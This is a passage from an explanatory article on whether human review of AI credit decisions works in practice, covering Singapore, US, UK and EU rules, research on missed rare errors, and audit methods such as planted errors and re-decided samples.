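Singapore's approach is closer to the FSB's. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, asks institutions in its guidelines to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A separate framework covers how AI agents' actions should be authorised, recorded and passed to a person. Wei You Pan describes both in a Business Times opinion piece, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, and argues that rejecting a loan may deserve human judgement, while assembling the documents for it may not. Pan works for MongoDB, a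 database company that sells software for AI systems.

### The United States and Britain

If the bakery were in the United States, no general federal law would require a human review of the refusal, even if the owner asked for one. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its rules require the lender to give the main specific reasons or, for some business applicants, to tell them that they can ask for reasons. Software can produce either notice. As in the Austrian case, the applicant may then spot a mistake that the lender missed.

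American bank regulators have focused on people who check the model as a whole. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they asked for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. They said this requires competence, the right incentives and enough influence to make a difference. In April 2026 they replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit model but not an AI agent that writes and sends credit refusals.

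Britain has moved away from the EU's version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Companies can automate most important decisions as long as they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British lender can therefore choose more freely between a real review of each file and full automation with a right to contest the result. As in the EU, a decision that a person only signs as a formality still counts as automated.

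The Bank of England's regulatory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, has separate principles for how larger banks manage and independently test their models. The Financial Conduct Authority relies mainly on its existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Lawyers writing on Mondaq argue that regulators and the public will hold firms and their senior managers responsible for the models they choose, and that a human in the loop will not fix a badly designed system.

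### A signature without a check

Most of these duties assume that a competent person with authority will notice when the model is wrong. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that the evidence does not show people can reliably do what these policies require. The policies may then do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame for its mistakes to frontline staff.

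Green wrote about governments, but the volume of files creates the same problem in a bank. Suppose an officer has six hours a day to confirm 120 recommended refusals, or three minutes for each. The model makes a serious mistake in one file out of 100, and finding it takes 20 minutes of careful reading. The officer can read only 18 files a day that carefully, so they will find a mistake about once every five or six working days and sign the other mistakes without noticing them.

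Mistakes are also harder to notice when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct a hasty answer, which suggests some of these mistakes come from answering too quickly. A loan officer who has just confirmed 99 correct refusals has a similar reason to expect the next one to be correct, although reading a loan file is different from searching a picture.

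The staff who see a doubtful refusal may also have no power to change it. HIIG describes a traffic-light system in German lending in which green means approval, red means refusal, and yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who decides. Front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority over green and red cases. If the bakery gets a red light, the employee who hears about the landlord cannot approve the loan, and the file may never reach the analyst who could.

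Staff sometimes find a way around this. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who wanted a mortgage, which the adviser had not expected the bank to be able to offer. A caseworker found the application reasonable and had it processed by hand, but only because the adviser asked. The interviews also showed that some employees did not know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI, or what the system's limits were. The researchers warn that such employees may accept the recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

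According to the Cyprus Mail, a survey by the market intelligence firm IDC, reported in December 2026, found that 24 percent of organisations already had AI agents in production in finance. Between 70 and 74 percent of finance and accounting respondents, depending on the task, either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. These figures combine two very different practices, so they do not show how many companies use each, and the survey does not show how well selective checking works.

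IDC warns of two risks. People can become overwhelmed by the number of decisions they review, or become less alert after a long period without problems, which IDC calls "vigilance atrophy". Both are plausible and fit the older research on complacency. However, the reported figures measure how companies organise checking, not how many errors staff miss, and the article gives no sample size or method. IDC also sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, so it has some commercial interest in persuading them to rethink their systems.

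Green's critique is stronger against duties that a bank can satisfy with a routine signature than against rights that apply when someone complains. A reviewer who handles a complaint has one file, a specific reason to doubt the decision and usually more than three minutes. If the reviewer also has the authority to approve the loan, the bakery has a much better chance than it had with the officer who clicked "confirm". But many people never complain, perhaps because they do not know their rights or assume that the bank must be right.

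### Finding out whether the check works

Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so, and letting the public review that evidence. A bank could apply the evidence requirement to its own staff. In The Business Times, Pan argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls, and should look for evidence that people catch serious problems there. Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one kind of banking customer-service agent. Costs that high would give a bank a commercial reason to find out whether the oversight works.

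Override records are the easiest place to start when checking whether human review works. The Zhejiang study showed that a lender can use ordinary loan records to estimate how often overrides help, at least for approvals. But a low override rate may mean either that officers are careless or that they read every file and the model rarely errs.

Planted errors can separate these explanations. The bank adds invented applications with known mistakes to the normal work and counts how many the officers catch. Suppose they catch 28 out of 40, or 70 percent, and find 35 real mistakes over the same period. If real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones, the model made about

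35 / 0.70 = 50

mistakes, so 15 got through. With only 40 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 53 to 83 percent, which would mean that between 7 and 31 got through. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this method can improve checking as well as measure it. In a 2007 follow-up with simulated luggage scans, Wolfe and colleagues gave people short periods with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. The participants then missed fewer rare targets when they returned to the normal task. Airports already add images of fictional weapons to luggage scans to test and train staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for loan officers, who have to judge reasons as well as spot objects.

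A third method is to have a specialist decide a random sample of confirmed refusals again, without seeing the model's recommendation or the first officer's answer. If the specialist finds no mistakes in n files, the true mistake rate is very likely below about 3/n, which is 6 percent for 50 files and 1 percent for 300. This limit covers only mistakes that the specialist would find, and the method finds factual errors and broken rules more easily than it finds refused applicants who would have repaid.

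A bank can have people supervise the whole system instead of improving the check on each file. IDC expects companies to move in this direction, with staff who monitor automated processes, investigate errors and fix their causes. These supervisors can see patterns that are not visible in any single file. Suppose the model normally approves 60 percent of restaurant applications and a data fault lowers this to 45 percent. An officer who handles five of these applications a month would expect three approvals and now sees two or three, which looks normal. A supervisor looking at all 400 applications that month would see 180 approvals instead of 240, a drop far too large to be chance.

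The same supervisor would never notice the bakery's case, because one misjudged lawsuit does not affect the monthly figures. A bank that moves its staff to this role still needs someone to handle individual complaints, and it must also meet the GDPR's conditions for solely automated decisions.

The evidence for system supervision is indirect. The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky supports letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident, and the car lender did better when its machine worked alone. Neither study tested whether supervisors notice when a model starts to fail. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch a display where little happens also applies, though software can monitor the approval rates and alert a person when they change.

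For companies that keep checking individual decisions, IDC recommends showing the original documents next to the AI's data, combining related alerts and reserving prominent warnings for real exceptions. The Cyprus Mail reports no test of these recommendations, but a bank could easily test them by changing the screen for half of its officers and planting the same errors for both groups.

### Flood scores and ESG ratings

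Most of the duties to keep a human check protect individuals, so they do not cover scores for buildings and companies. The table shows when the three EU laws apply.

| Decision or score | GDPR, Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loan of €10,000 | If solely automated | If automated processing is involved | From December 2027, if the system is AI |
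| Oven loan to a sole trader | If solely automated | No | From December 2027, if the system is AI |
| Oven loan to a limited company | Generally no | No | Generally no |
| Flood score for a warehouse | No | No | No |
| ESG rating of a listed company | No | No | No |

The lines between these cases are not always clear. If the bank refuses the limited company because of its owner's personal credit score, the owner may have rights over that score. A lender can also use a flood score to decide on a person's mortgage. The law would then cover the decision, but the reviewer would still depend on a vendor's score that is very hard to check.

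ESG ratings have their own EU law, Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026. Agencies that sell ratings in the EU need authorisation or another form of approval, and the European Securities and Markets Authority supervises them. The agencies must use rigorous, systematic methods, review those methods regularly and manage conflicts of interest. They must also publish information on their methods and data sources, including their use of AI and its limitations.

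These rules should help an investor see why one agency gives the food company 75 and another gives it 38. They do not require the agencies to agree on what to measure or to have a person approve each rating. An agency could let a language model score thousands of reports as long as it disclosed what it was doing and met the other requirements.

The regulation also excludes ratings that a bank or fund produces only for internal use. If a bank's analysts have a language model score company reports and use the scores to choose investments, neither this law nor the AI Act's high-risk duties require anyone to check the scores. The FSB's practices cover such a system, but they are voluntary, and the amount of oversight they call for depends on how important and risky the bank considers the use to be.
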